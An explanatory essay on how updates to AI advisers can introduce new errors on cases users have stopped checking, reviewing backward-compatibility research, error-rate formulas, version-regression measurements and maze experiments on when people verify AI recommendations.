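# How model updates affect expert users' reliance on AI recommendations they can quickly verify

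## What changes for an expert when an AI adviser is updated

Doctors, programmers, loan officers and many other professionals now work with an AI adviser, a computer model that examines a case and recommends what to do, while the professional makes the final decision. From time to time the developer updates the adviser, with or without telling its users, by replacing the model with another version, usually because more training data or a better algorithm has become available. According to *Creating better AI partners* (2019), a Microsoft article about research on how updates affect users, developers at the time judged updates by the performance of the model alone, often its accuracy on a benchmark dataset. But the quality of a professional's decisions also depends on which recommendations she accepts, looks into or overrides, and she formed those habits with the old version. A more accurate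 model can therefore improve her decisions, leave them much the same, or make them worse.

### The decision cycle

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, describe this kind of work as a cycle that repeats with every case. The AI, which may be mistaken, recommends an action, the person decides what to do, and the environment returns a reward that reflects how good the decision was and how long it took. The person therefore sees a result after every decision. Biswas (2026), in *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System*, simulates users who can solve the task alone, accept the AI's answer unchecked, or check it. This model assumes that users find out whether an answer is right only by checking it, and that unchecked use leaves a weaker, optimistically biased impression. In real jobs, feedback ranges from a program crash that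 shows a programmer the error the same afternoon to a medical decision whose result the doctor may never learn.

Bansal and colleagues illustrate the effect of an update with an imaginary doctor who decides which patients to enrol, at discharge, in an expensive support programme that makes readmission less likely. An AI system predicts which patients will be readmitted, and it is right 95% of the time. After a year, she has learned that she can rely on its predictions for elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is right 98% of the time but makes errors on elderly patients. She doesn't know this, so she keeps accepting its recommendations for them and takes the wrong action for some.

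Her mental model of the AI is her belief about where it is right and where it is wrong. The AI's error pattern is the kinds of case it tends to get wrong. A new error is a mistake the updated model makes on a case the old model got right, and a compatible update is one that introduces few or no new errors. In the example, she still has the same mental model after the error pattern has changed.

An update that makes the system more accurate can still leave a doctor making more mistakes, but it doesn't always. Suppose the old version makes 50 mistakes among 1,000 patients and the new one makes 20, all on elderly patients. If the doctor accepts all 20, she is worse off only if she used to correct more than 30 of the old version's 50. She may also lose some of the update's benefit, because she will keep second-guessing the system's advice about younger patients, which has improved.

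The 95% and 98% are generous assumptions. *Machine Learning Prediction of 90-Day Readmission and Mortality in General Internal Medicine* (Al Wahaibi, Al Jaadi and colleagues, 2026) fitted six kinds of model to the records of 881 patients. The best readmission model had a 64.5% chance of ranking a patient who came back as riskier than one who did not, compared with 50% for a coin toss. A third of the patients came back within 90 days, so predicting "no return" for everybody would have been right about two times in three. *Data-Driven Decisions for Reducing Readmissions for Heart Failure* (Bayati, Braverman and colleagues, 2014), which describes one of the real projects behind the example, gave limited accuracy as a reason hospitals had made little use of such predictions. A real doctor would therefore have less reason to leave any group of patients to the system. The mechanism still applies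 at lower accuracy, though, because it needs only a group of cases that the user has stopped examining and an update that introduces errors there.

Whether the doctor discovers the new errors afterwards depends on which way the model was wrong. If it wrongly predicts that a patient will stay well, she leaves the patient out of the programme, the patient returns within the month, and anyone who looks up the old prediction can see the mistake. If it wrongly predicts a return, she enrols the patient, the patient stays at home, and nobody can tell whether the prediction was wrong or the programme worked. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, describe the same difficulty with warnings of septic shock. A model forecasts that a patient's blood pressure will drop, the doctors give fluids and hydrocortisone, the pressure holds, and a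 correct warning looks like a false alarm. Doctors therefore learn little from such outcomes about the accuracy of either the old version or the new one.

### Reliance, expertise and checking

Reliance is the behaviour of acting on a recommendation, whereas trust is an attitude, roughly the expectation that a system will help one reach one's goals when the situation is uncertain and one has something to lose. Lee and See, who drew this distinction for automated systems in their review *Trust in automation*, hold that trust guides reliance but doesn't fully determine it. For example, an operator may trust a system but lack the time to engage it. Trust and reliance can even favour different sources. In the interviews and think-aloud sessions of *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students credited human teaching staff with more authority than AI but relied more on the AI, which was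 socially easier to approach. A survey that finds unchanged trust after an update is therefore weak evidence about whether users still check the new model's recommendations.

Over-reliance is accepting wrong recommendations, and under-reliance is rejecting right ones. Both terms depend only on the result, not on whether the person chose sensibly. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) illustrates this with an extreme case. Someone who is right 60% of the time accepts advice from an AI that is right 99.999% of the time, and the advice happens to be wrong. Judged by the result, this is over-reliance, yet the person had no better policy available. The doctor in the readmission example is in a similar position on the morning after the update. Her policy for elderly patients was reasonable the day before, and she has received no reason to drop it.

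An expert user can judge the task without the AI, which is different from having long experience with the AI itself. A cardiologist in her first week at a hospital has the expertise but no experience with the hospital's software, while a clerk who has entered its recommendations for five years may have the experience but not the expertise. An update can make years of experience with the tool misleading, because that experience was with the old model, but it doesn't affect what the cardiologist knows about the heart. Checking a recommendation depends on this kind of knowledge because, as Fok and Weld point out, people can verify an answer only if they know enough about the task to recognise a correct one.

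Most of the evidence on reliance comes from novices. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people follow AI advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong, and 20 of them used novices. Findings about novices' attention or habits may carry over to experts, but there is much less reason to expect this of findings about novices' ability to spot mistakes.

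Fok and Weld use a maze to show that checking an answer is also different from redoing the work. To find out whether any path leads to the exit, a person may have to search the whole maze, but if the AI draws a valid path, the person can confirm that one exists just by tracing it. Quick verification is a check like this, which takes much less time and effort than doing the task from scratch. The check may work in only one direction, because a drawn path that runs through a wall does not prove that the maze has no solution.

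Everyday examples are less clear-cut than mazes. When a face-recognition system proposes that two photographs show the same person, an examiner can compare them side by side. When an AI writes code, a programmer can run a test and see within seconds whether it passes, though a pass covers only what was tested. Other checks are only borderline quick. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, imagines an analyst who needs ninety minutes to write a one-page brief by hand. Starting from an AI draft, she takes thirty-four minutes, which includes comparing the figures with the companies' filings and correcting two of them. A colleague who reads the same draft, likes it and passes it on takes six minutes.

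Those six minutes explain why experts may skip even a quick check. Checking a recommendation can take much less effort than redoing the work but still much more than accepting it unchecked. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) makes this comparison for code review, where reading every change, reconstructing what the code should do and running the tests takes far more effort than clicking "approve". *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) cites evidence that people rely on an AI more when checking its output takes a lot of effort.

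Some recommendations, such as a forecast of readmission, can't be checked quickly. The doctor can reread the patient's notes and form her own opinion, but then she is making the forecast again, and her opinion may be no better than the model's. She can only find out whether the forecast was right over the following weeks. The readmission example is rather unusual because the doctor can rely only on her mental model of the AI's errors to decide which recommendations to accept. When an update changes the error pattern, she has no other protection. An examiner who can compare two photographs also has evidence about the case itself, which doesn't depend on what the old model used to get wrong.

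### How many errors get through

How much that extra evidence is worth depends on two quantities. The checking rate is the share of recommendations that the user verifies before acting. The catch rate is the share of wrong recommendations that a check exposes when the user makes one. A wrong recommendation gets through unless the user checks it and the check exposes it, which gives:

*errors that get through = error rate × (1 − checking rate × catch rate)*

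Recent formal work uses similar expressions. Lijo multiplies the AI's error rate by the chance that a check of a given length misses the error. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) also makes the chance of detection depend on how much effort a worker puts into verifying. It is useful to separate the checking rate from the catch rate when studying updates, because an update may change either one without changing the other.

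Suppose an AI gives recommendations on 1,000 cases and is wrong on 10% of them. The expert checks 90% of the recommendations and catches 90% of the errors in those she checks. These numbers are illustrative and don't come from a study.

| Situation | Wrong recommendations | Checking rate | Catch rate | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 100 | 90% | 90% | 19 |
| Updated model, nothing else changes | 50 | 90% | 90% | 9.5 |
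| Updated model, the expert checks less | 50 | 50% | 90% | 27.5 |
| Updated model, the check exposes less | 50 | 90% | 50% | 27.5 |

If an update halves the AI's errors, half as many get through, provided that the expert checks as often as before and her checks catch the same share of errors. If either rate drops to 50%, more errors get through than before the update, even though the AI makes half as many.

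The share of errors the expert catches has to fall fairly far before she is worse off than she was before the update. With 50 wrong recommendations, fewer than the old total of 19 get through as long as her checks expose more than 62% of them, compared with 81% before. If she catches 90% of the errors in the recommendations she checks, she could check only about 70% of recommendations and still let slightly fewer errors through than before. A large enough improvement removes the problem altogether. If the update cut the error rate to 1%, only 10 errors would get through even if she stopped checking. The risk is greatest when an update makes the adviser only modestly better.

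The checking rate in the expression also assumes that the expert checks wrong recommendations as often as right ones. An expert with a good mental model of the AI checks the wrong ones more often. Suppose she checks only 300 of the 1,000 recommendations, but picks the kinds on which she has seen the old model fail, and all 100 errors are among them. At a catch rate of 90%, only 10 errors get through. Now suppose the update halves the errors but moves them all into the other 700 cases. If she keeps checking the same 300, all 50 errors get through, and a log of her work would show no change in her checking. The relevant rate is how often she checks wrong recommendations, which can fall sharply even if she checks just as many recommendations overall.

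An expert who finds an error may still make the wrong decision. Huang and colleagues account for this by multiplying the chance of detection by the chance that the worker then does the task correctly, which is 75% in their worked example. At that rate, the expert using the old model above would correct about 61 of the 81 errors she finds, leaving about 39 wrong decisions instead of 19. Expertise in the task again matters more than familiarity with the tool.

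Both rates could plausibly fall after an update. An expert who meets fewer mistakes may start to feel that checking is a waste of time, which researchers call complacency. A programmer's tests may cover the mistakes the old model made but not the part of the code where the new one goes wrong. But an expert who learns of the update might also check more for a while. We cannot calculate which of these will happen. It depends on whether experts check when a check is quick, whether they notice that the model has changed, and whether their usual check catches the new errors.

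## The view that new errors hurt because users rely on learned error patterns

*Updates in Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019), the full version of the workshop article that contains the readmission example, argues that a more accurate version of an AI can lead to worse decisions because users like the doctor have learned which cases the old version gets wrong and save their own effort for those. This habit works well only while the AI keeps failing on the same kinds of cases.

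Ordinary training doesn't preserve a model's old pattern of errors. A developer trains a model by minimising a penalty for wrong answers, and Bansal and colleagues point out that the usual penalty depends only on the true answer and the new model's confidence. A new version that gains twelve right answers and loses ten old ones therefore does about as well in training as one that gains two and loses none. The first is much worse for the user, because she may have stopped checking the ten answers it now gets wrong. Bansal and colleagues borrow the term "backward compatible" from software engineering, where it describes a new version of a component that still works with the older programs that depend on it. In their use of the term, the user's mental model takes the place of those programs.

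### Local and global compatibility

An update is locally compatible with a particular user if the new version is right wherever she trusts the AI and the old version was right. With h₁ for the old version and h₂ for the new one, the definition reads:

*for every case x: [m(x) and A(x, h₁(x))] ⇒ A(x, h₂(x))*

Here m(x) means that the user trusts the AI on case x, and A(x, u) means that u is the right action for that case. An update is globally compatible if the new version is right wherever the old one was, whether or not anyone trusted it there. The condition m(x) then drops out:

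*for every case x: A(x, h₁(x)) ⇒ A(x, h₂(x))*

A globally compatible update is locally compatible for every user. Bansal and colleagues offer the global definition because a developer with many users can't easily track what each one has learned or give each one a different model.

Suppose the doctor in the readmission example accepts predictions for elderly patients but always reads younger patients' notes and decides for herself. If the new version's errors all concern younger patients, the update is locally compatible for her, but it may not be for a colleague with different habits. A developer can test for global compatibility with a set of cases and their correct answers, but testing for local compatibility also requires knowing which predictions the user trusts.

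Few updates will meet the global condition completely, so the researchers measure how close an update comes with a compatibility score:

*compatibility score = cases that both versions get right ÷ cases that the old version gets right*

An update scores 1 if it introduces no new errors and 0 if it fails on every case that the old version got right. Bansal and colleagues mistakenly say that the score will also be 0 if all the errors are new. Suppose that, among 1,000 patients, the old version is 95% accurate and gets 950 right, while the new version is 98% accurate and makes 20 mistakes. Even if all 20 are new errors, the new version still gets 930 of those 950 right, so the score is 930/950, or about 0.98.

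If the 20 mistakes fell at random among the 1,000 patients, about 19 would be in cases the old version got right, and the score would again be 0.98. For accurate models, the score stays close to 1 wherever the errors fall, so a developer who read 0.98 as nearly perfect could approve an update that misleads the doctor. The share of the new version's errors that fall in cases the old version got right is easier to interpret, because it is 0% for a fully compatible update and 100% in this worst case.

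The score also gives every case the same weight, although new errors do most harm where the user has stopped checking the predictions. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 patients are elderly, and the old version got all of them right, so the doctor accepts predictions for them without checking. If all 20 new errors fall in this group, one in ten of those unchecked predictions is now wrong. The group's score is 180/200, or 0.90, while the overall score is still 0.98.

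### The experiment

To test whether new errors make people's decisions worse, Bansal and colleagues built a web game and hired workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, to play it. The workers decide whether each object on an imaginary assembly line is defective. An AI called Marvin recommends an answer. They can accept it or press a "compute" button, which stands for doing the task themselves and always gives the right answer. The game then shows them the reward.

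The game decides at random which objects are defective, so nobody can be an expert at this task. The only thing a worker can learn is when Marvin is wrong. Its errors follow a rule about visible features, such as colour, shape and size, so it might fail on every blue square. The researchers chose this design because, they argue, using real professionals and a real AI would have given them less control over the AI's errors, and they might mostly have measured how much each person knew about the field.

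A worker earns 4 cents for accepting a right recommendation, loses 16 cents for accepting a wrong one, and earns nothing for choosing "compute". At first, Marvin is right 80% of the time, so a worker who accepts every recommendation also earns nothing on average. Out of 100 recommendations, she gains 4 cents on 80 and loses 16 cents on 20. She makes money only by learning which recommendations to accept.

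The game in the update experiment lasted 150 rounds, and Marvin's accuracy rose from 80% to 85% at round 75. For one group of workers, the error rule stayed the same. A second group got a compatible update, which narrowed the rule, for example from blue squares to small blue squares, so they already expected every remaining error. The third group got an update that introduced errors on objects Marvin used to get right.

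Before the update, the workers learned Marvin's errors and their scores levelled off. After the incompatible update, scores fell below the level the researchers expected with the old, less accurate Marvin, and then recovered as workers learned the new rule. The compatible update raised scores.

The "no update" level in this comparison was extended from the results of earlier games, not measured in a separate group that played all 150 rounds. Bansal (2021) explains in *Three Maxims for Developing Human-Centered AI for Decision Making*, a doctoral thesis that reprints the study, that this assumes workers had nothing left to learn by round 75. If they would have kept improving, the incompatible update did more harm than the comparison suggests, and the compatible update helped less.

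Other games on the same platform support the claim that workers were using a learned pattern. The researchers asked workers when they thought Marvin was wrong, and graded the replies without looking at the scores. Workers who described the rule correctly earned the most, those who described part of it came next, and those who were unsure or mistaken earned the least. For each condition in these games, the researchers hired 25 workers and discarded the lowest-scoring quarter to remove people who weren't really trying, which left about 19. This probably also removed some honest workers who had failed to learn the rule.

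*Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) traces how one worker learned that the AI, Marvin, failed on small circles. After losing money on a small red circle, she began to override Marvin on those. She then lost money on small blue circles and began to override it on those too. After one more mistake on a small red circle, she treated all small circles alike. Most of her wrong decisions came before round 45. She needed dozens of rounds to learn a rule with only two features, even though she saw the result after every round.

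People can also learn an error pattern only if it is fairly regular. Scores fell when the rule had more parts, when the objects had more visible features and when Marvin's errors were partly random. They were lowest when Marvin sometimes failed on objects outside the rule too. Bansal reports that the share of workers who chose the better action in that condition stayed near 50%. This limits how far the argument applies, because an update can only disrupt habits that users were able to form. Users whose old AI failed unpredictably never learned when to trust it, so a change in its errors harms them less.

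### What an outdated habit costs

The game's payoffs allow a rough calculation of how much a worker gains from a learned error pattern and how much she loses once it is out of date. The figures below are illustrative, not experimental results. They assume 100 objects, a worker who knows exactly which 20 the old Marvin gets wrong, and the worst possible update, in which all 15 of the updated Marvin's errors fall among the 80 objects she accepts.

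| Marvin | What the worker does | Recommendations accepted | Wrong ones among them | Earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | Follows the pattern she has learned | 80 | 0 | 320 cents |
| Updated version | Keeps the same habits | 80 | 15 | 20 cents |
| Updated version | Accepts everything | 100 | 15 | 100 cents |
| Updated version | Follows the new pattern after relearning | 85 | 0 | 340 cents |

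Each new error costs the worker 20 cents, because she loses the 4 cents she would have earned and has to pay 16. Once she has relearned the error pattern, the update earns her an extra 20 cents per 100 objects, so a single unexpected error cancels that gain. Until then, her knowledge of the old Marvin makes her do worse than a newcomer who accepts everything.

The heavy penalty for mistakes explains only part of the loss. If accepting a wrong recommendation cost 4 cents instead of 16, she would still earn only 200 cents after the update with the same habits, compared with 320 before. If the update were compatible, with all 15 errors among the 20 objects on which she already presses "compute", she would still earn 320 cents with her old habits, and could earn 340 by finding the five that Marvin now gets right.

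Whether the worst-case update harms her in the long run depends on how quickly she relearns and how long she then uses the new version. She earns 3 cents less per object than before the update while she keeps her old habits, and 0.2 cents more once she has relearned. She therefore needs 15 objects after relearning to recover the loss from each one she handles the old way. With only 75 rounds left in the game, she would have to relearn within four to come out ahead. The game's length therefore made it very hard for a badly incompatible update to increase total earnings.

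Over thousands of cases with the same version, a professional's later gains could well outweigh the earlier losses. Offsetting losses with gains is reasonable for small loans, but not when errors can cause deaths. The view is therefore most convincing for the weeks or months after an update, and for jobs in which a few bad decisions do lasting damage.

### How often updates introduce new errors

The researchers added the new errors to the game themselves. They also tested, without users, whether ordinary retraining produces such errors, using data on criminal reoffending, credit default and deaths in hospital. For each outcome, they trained one model on 200 examples and another on 5,000, treated the second as an update of the first, and averaged the results over 500 runs. The ranking figures in the table give the chance that a model ranks a random person who reoffended, defaulted or died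 as riskier than a random person who didn't.

| Prediction | Kind of model | Ranking, old version | Ranking, new version | Compatibility score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending | Logistic regression | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Credit default | Logistic regression | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Death in hospital | Logistic regression | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.40 |
| Reoffending | Small neural network | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.53 |
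| Credit default | Small neural network | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Death in hospital | Small neural network | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.76 |

Every update improved the ranking of patients but lost at least 24% of the old version's right answers. The lowest score, 0.40, means the new version lost 60% of them. It could then match the old version's accuracy only if the old version was right at most 62.5% of the time. If the old version was right more often than that, the new one must give fewer right answers overall, even though it ranks patients better. The jump from 200 to 5,000 training examples is also extreme. A model trained on only 200 examples gets some cases right by luck, and a hospital that adds one more year of records to a large database would probably see a much smaller change. Bansal and colleagues show that retraining can produce many new errors, and they propose a training method to reduce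 them, but these scores are a poor guide to how many new errors a typical update brings.

Measurements on actual releases of language models give a better idea of how often updates introduce new errors. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) compared five pairs of successive versions from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families on six standard tests. It measured the share of the old version's right answers that the new version got wrong, which is 1 minus the compatibility score.

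| Test | Right answers lost, lowest and highest of five updates |
|---|---|
| School maths word problems (GSM8K) | 2.6% to 23.6% |
| Harder maths problems (MATH) | 5.2% to 55.2% |
| Multiple-choice questions from many fields (MMLU-Pro) | 24.7% to 29.3% |
| Graduate-level multiple-choice questions (GPQA) | 29.4% to 47.2% |
| Short programs (HumanEval) | 10.4% to 25.4% |
| Short programs (MBPP) | 10.1% to 14.0% |

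In one of the problems that only the older model solved, Judy teaches five classes each weekday and eight on Saturday, and each class has 15 students who each pay $15. Qwen2.5 gave the correct weekly total, $7,425. Its successor, Qwen3, gave $2,925, which is the total if the weekday classes are counted for only one day. A user who had learned that the model could handle such problems would have had no reason to check the new answer.

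The highest rates of new errors come from tasks on which the old version was poor. The older Mistral model had solved only 449 of the 5,000 problems on the MATH test, and the newer one got 248 of those wrong. A sensible expert would not have accepted the older model's answers unchecked. On the school maths problems, Qwen2.5 had been right on 1,196 out of about 1,300, and Qwen3 got 31 of those wrong. Low rates like this can still cause trouble, since they tend to occur where the model has been most reliable and users have most reason to stop checking. The results on short programs are more relevant to programmers. Qwen2.5 had written correct programs for 125 HumanEval tasks, and Qwen3 got 15 of those wrong, or about one in eight.

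New errors would be less dangerous if they appeared mainly where the old version was unsure, because an experienced user might be careful there anyway. Sheng and Lu found this tendency on the multiple-choice tests. On HumanEval, however, the old version's confidence was little better than chance at predicting which of its correct answers the new version would get wrong. All these models are small, and none of them used a separate reasoning phase, so the exact rates may not apply to the much stronger models that professionals now use.

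A single run can also mislead, because a language model may answer the same question differently on another try. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) therefore asked each version 2,000 multiple-choice questions ten times each and counted only changes too large for this variation to explain. From Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3, accuracy rose only from 44.9% to 47.7%, because the model got reliably better at 15.3% of the questions but reliably worse at 12.7%. The 12.7% figure is uncertain, since shuffling the version labels could produce as many losses by chance.

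The differences between fields were too large to be due to chance. Qwen 3 improved in economics, physics and psychology but got worse in law. In a similar comparison, Llama 3.1 improved in economics, law and psychology but got worse in physics. An economist and a lawyer who both used Qwen would have had opposite experiences of the same update, and neither could have predicted this from the overall accuracy. Of these measurements, this one is closest to the readmission example, in which the losses fall on one recognisable group of cases.

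The rate of new errors varies just as widely across updates to more recent commercial models. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) had successive versions of four model families grade how relevant a passage is to a search query, from 0 to 3, and compared the grades with human ones. With a simple fixed prompt, the update from Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash turned 2.3% of grades from right to wrong. The figure was 5.7% from Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to 3.5, and 28.0% from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini.

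These figures fit the accuracy results only if they are shares of all grades, although Yu and colleagues describe them as shares of the grades that the older version got right. GPT-4o Mini graded about 58% of the passages correctly and GPT-5 Mini about 37%, a drop of 21 percentage points. Losing 28% of GPT-4o Mini's correct grades would explain only 16 of those points. As shares of the older version's correct grades, the losses are roughly 5%, 11% and 48%.

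The largest of them came with a fall in accuracy, so it doesn't show a better model making new errors. The Flash Lite update does, because accuracy rose while about one in nine previously correct grades became wrong. Some of these changes are minor, since a passage whose grade moved from 2 to 3 counts as an error just like one whose grade moved from 0 to 3.

Google released four versions of Gemini Flash, from 3.5 to 3.8, between May and September 2026. At that pace, users may still be learning one version's errors when the next arrives, leaving even a good update little time to make up for the effort of relearning. Programmers may have to relearn more than which tasks the model gets right. *RobuNFR* (2025) compared two versions of each of three models and reports that updates traded the correctness of code against other qualities, including readability and speed.

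These measurements leave little doubt that updates normally introduce new errors, even when they raise accuracy. But the measurements didn't involve users, so they can't show how many of the new errors fall on cases that users have stopped checking.

### Crowd workers and experts

The 2019 update experiment tested only crowd workers playing an artificial game, so one can fairly object that it provides little evidence about experts. A cardiologist may reject a strange recommendation because it makes no medical sense, without having learned that the software fails on such patients. A worker looking at a blue square has no comparable knowledge and can rely only on the error pattern learned during the game.

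The objection is strong regarding the size of the effect. Marvin's errors followed a simple rule, while real models fail in less regular ways, so experts may form vaguer habits that an update disrupts less. The "compute" button was never wrong, but a doctor who overrides a prediction can be, so knowing when to override is less valuable to her than it was to the workers. However, the game probably understates the harm in one respect, because the workers saw the consequences of each new error at once and could start to relearn. The doctor in the readmission example, whose feedback is slow and sometimes unclear, could keep an outdated habit for much longer.

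The objection applies less to the mechanism itself. A busy expert can stop examining a group of recommendations as easily as anyone, and her medical knowledge doesn't help with predictions she no longer thinks about. The game can't show whether experts form such habits, and there is little other evidence. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) reports that little earlier research had compared how different patterns of AI error affect the people who work with the system.

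The experiment also gave workers no quick way to check a recommendation. A worker who doubted Marvin could only press "compute", which redid the whole task and cost her the 4 cents she would have earned by accepting a correct recommendation. Bansal acknowledges that users who can quickly confirm a recommendation may not need a mental model of the AI's errors.

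## The view that quick checking makes the error pattern unimportant

In the discussion of their 2019 update study, Bansal and colleagues make an exception for cases where "the human can quickly validate the correctness of the recommendation". If this exception holds, an update can move the errors to different cases without harming an expert who checks.

The argument has four premises. The check must be quick compared with doing the task. The expert must make it every time, even on the kinds of case where the AI has always been right. The check must expose every kind of error. And when she knows a recommendation is wrong, she must be able to find the right answer. If all four hold, she never accepts a wrong recommendation, and each error only adds the time she needs to redo that case. A version with 15 errors per 100 cases is then better than one with 20, whichever cases the errors occur in.

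The conclusion holds even if the check is imperfect. If the expert chooses which recommendations to check at random, and her checks catch the same share of every kind of error, a more accurate version still lets fewer errors through. The argument fails only if she is more likely to catch errors in some cases than in others, because an update can then move errors to cases where she is less likely to catch them.

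The 2019 experiment didn't test any of this, because its "compute" button was too expensive to serve as a quick check. In the worst-case update, all 15 of Marvin's errors fall among the 80 objects that the worker accepts. She would still make 20 cents by accepting all 80, but nothing by pressing "compute" for all of them. So even a worker who knew there were new errors, but not where they were, would have earned more by accepting all 80 than by computing them all.

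### When a check is worth making

Someone who wants the best result for the least effort will check a recommendation when:

*believed error rate × catch rate × loss avoided > cost of the check*

The loss avoided is the loss from acting on a wrong recommendation minus the loss from dealing with it after the check exposes it. The rule assumes that the check never makes a correct recommendation look wrong.

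After the worst-case update, 18.75% of the recommendations that the worker trusts are wrong, and she avoids a loss of 16 cents each time she catches one. A perfect check would catch every error, so it would be worth up to 0.1875 × 16 = 3 cents per object. If the game had offered perfect checks for 1 cent each, a worker who used one on each of the 80 objects would have earned 180 cents on them instead of 20.

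But the worker believes that these objects are safe. If she thinks the AI is never wrong about them, the left side of the rule is zero, and she has no reason to make a check that costs even a tenth of a cent. A 1-cent check would be worth making only if she believed that more than 6.25% of these recommendations were wrong. A cheaper check is justified at a lower expected error rate, but that rate must still be above zero. Whether she checks at all can therefore depend on her mental model, which quick checking was supposed to make unnecessary.

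Lijo derives a similar threshold for a worker who can spend as long as she likes checking. In one example, a mistake in a draft takes five minutes to find on average, ten minutes to repair, and ten hours to sort out if it goes unnoticed. Checking then saves time only if more than about 0.85% of drafts contain a mistake. Suppose an analyst has good reason to think that the AI's error rate for one kind of brief is below this threshold, and an update raises it to 5%. If she keeps accepting the drafts unchecked, she can expect to spend an average of 30 minutes per draft sorting out mistakes later. Checking each draft for about nine minutes would reduce the expected total time per draft to about 14 minutes, including the checking.

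The strongest reason to value quick checks also comes from this model. If the analyst could find mistakes in half the time, the threshold would also halve, and an analyst who knew the true error rate would let half as many mistakes through. The benefit depends on her not badly underestimating that rate.

Lijo tested the effect of such an underestimate on an AI model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, which reviewed financial briefs drafted by another AI. Each brief contained nine figures, and the reviewer could look up the lines of the company accounts behind them. Its instructions counted a lookup as 3 minutes and a missed error as 10 hours, so checking all nine figures was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of drafts contained an error. The actual rate was 30%. When Lijo gave the reviewer this rate, it made lookups for all 40 drafts and no wrong figure got through. When told the rate was 3%, it made no lookup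 for 29 of the 40, and a wrong figure got through in nine.

The false error rate did harm only by making the reviewer check less often. Whenever the reviewer looked up a line that exposed a wrong figure, it corrected the figure. A warning to treat the stated record as unverified made little difference, since 26 of 40 reviews called the 3% error rate unverified and then checked nothing. The reviewer was an AI applying the costs given in its instructions, so the experiment can't show how people would behave. It does show that a reliable check gives little protection to a user who concludes from a false error rate that checking isn't worthwhile.

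Users can also fail to check consistently, even when a check is available. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), a study of people who searched for information with a chatbot, 87% of participants used a fact-checking tool at least once, but over-reliance persisted. Some participants asked the same chatbot to confirm what it had just told them.

A fixed habit of checking avoids the problem because it doesn't depend on what the user believes about each case. A programmer whose software runs the tests after every change doesn't have to suspect an error first. But where checking takes effort, the habit wastes that effort while the AI is reliable. Before the update, a worker who spent 1 cent checking each of her 80 safe objects would have lost 80 of her 320 cents and found no errors. After the worst-case update, the same habit would earn her 160 cents more per 100 objects than trusting the old pattern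 would. To break even, she would need one object under the outdated belief for every two she had handled safely before. Someone who stops checking after a long run of correct recommendations therefore isn't necessarily careless.

Spot checks take less effort and can still reveal that something has changed. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) models how often users should confirm an AI agent's steps during a long task. It argues that as agents make fewer errors, the purpose of checking shifts from catching frequent mistakes toward keeping the user's trust in line with the agent's real accuracy. It also suggests studying checks that would be mandatory for high-stakes actions, however accurate the system seemed.

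Suppose a worker thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that an update has put 15 errors among her 80 trusted objects. She would then estimate the error rate at just under 2%, which is too low to justify a 1-cent check on any single object. Ten checks would cost 10 cents, but if the errors were there, she would find at least one 87% of the time. She could then check the remaining objects, at a gain of 2 cents each. On average, the ten checks would recover their cost if she had about 40 more such objects to handle. This calculation applies to work in which she wouldn't otherwise discover the errors, unlike the game, where she would have learned of them from her score. It also requires her to suspect that the model has changed.

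### Five studies of checking in mazes

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) tested whether people respond to the effort and benefit of checking an AI's answer. They ran five studies with 731 people recruited online. Earlier researchers had often attributed over-reliance to cognitive biases or misplaced trust, but Vasconcelos and colleagues treat it as a choice between strategies. A person can accept the AI's answer with almost no effort, do the task alone, or verify the answer, perhaps with the help of an explanation. She should accept mistakes less often when the answer is easier to verify and when she gains more from being right.

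Participants had to work out which of four exits a maze led to. The easy mazes were 10 squares wide, the medium ones 25 and the hard ones 50. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people achieved alone in pilot tests. Some participants also saw an explanation, usually the AI's path drawn on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the path ran through a wall, so anyone who traced it could see the mistake. Participants learned whether their answers were right during practice but not during the test.

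| Study | Participants | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 340 | Suggested exit alone, or with the path drawn | The path reduced over-reliance in hard mazes, with no clear effect in easy or medium ones |
| 2 | 340, half of them from study 1 | Path drawn on the maze, or written out as directions ("left, up, right") | Over-reliance was lower with the drawn path, in medium and hard mazes |
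| 3 | 286, only 31 of them new | The earlier conditions, plus a path that stopped at the wall or turned blue beyond it | Nobody accepted a wrong exit when the path turned blue |
| 4 | 114 | Bonus of 1 cent or 50 cents for each right answer | Over-reliance was lower with the larger bonus |
| 5 | 76 | How much pay people would give up to get an explanation | They gave up more in medium mazes than in easy ones, and more for a drawn path than for written directions |

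The studies support the idea that people check more when checking saves them a lot of work. Tracing the AI's drawn path through an easy maze takes about as much effort as solving the maze, so the drawing adds little, but in a hard maze it replaces a long search. Written directions also describe the whole path, but following them through a large maze is laborious, and participants who had them accepted about as many wrong exits as those with no explanation. Vasconcelos and colleagues had expected the drawn path to help in medium mazes too, but it didn't, so the saving probably has to be large before behaviour changes.

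The effect may also depend on the task. Before the maze studies, the researchers preregistered two similar experiments in which people answered questions about Wikipedia passages and the AI highlighted the relevant text. The effect looked small, so they stopped early. They suspect that even their hard version, with five paragraphs instead of one, was too easy, because many participants said they had just skimmed the text.

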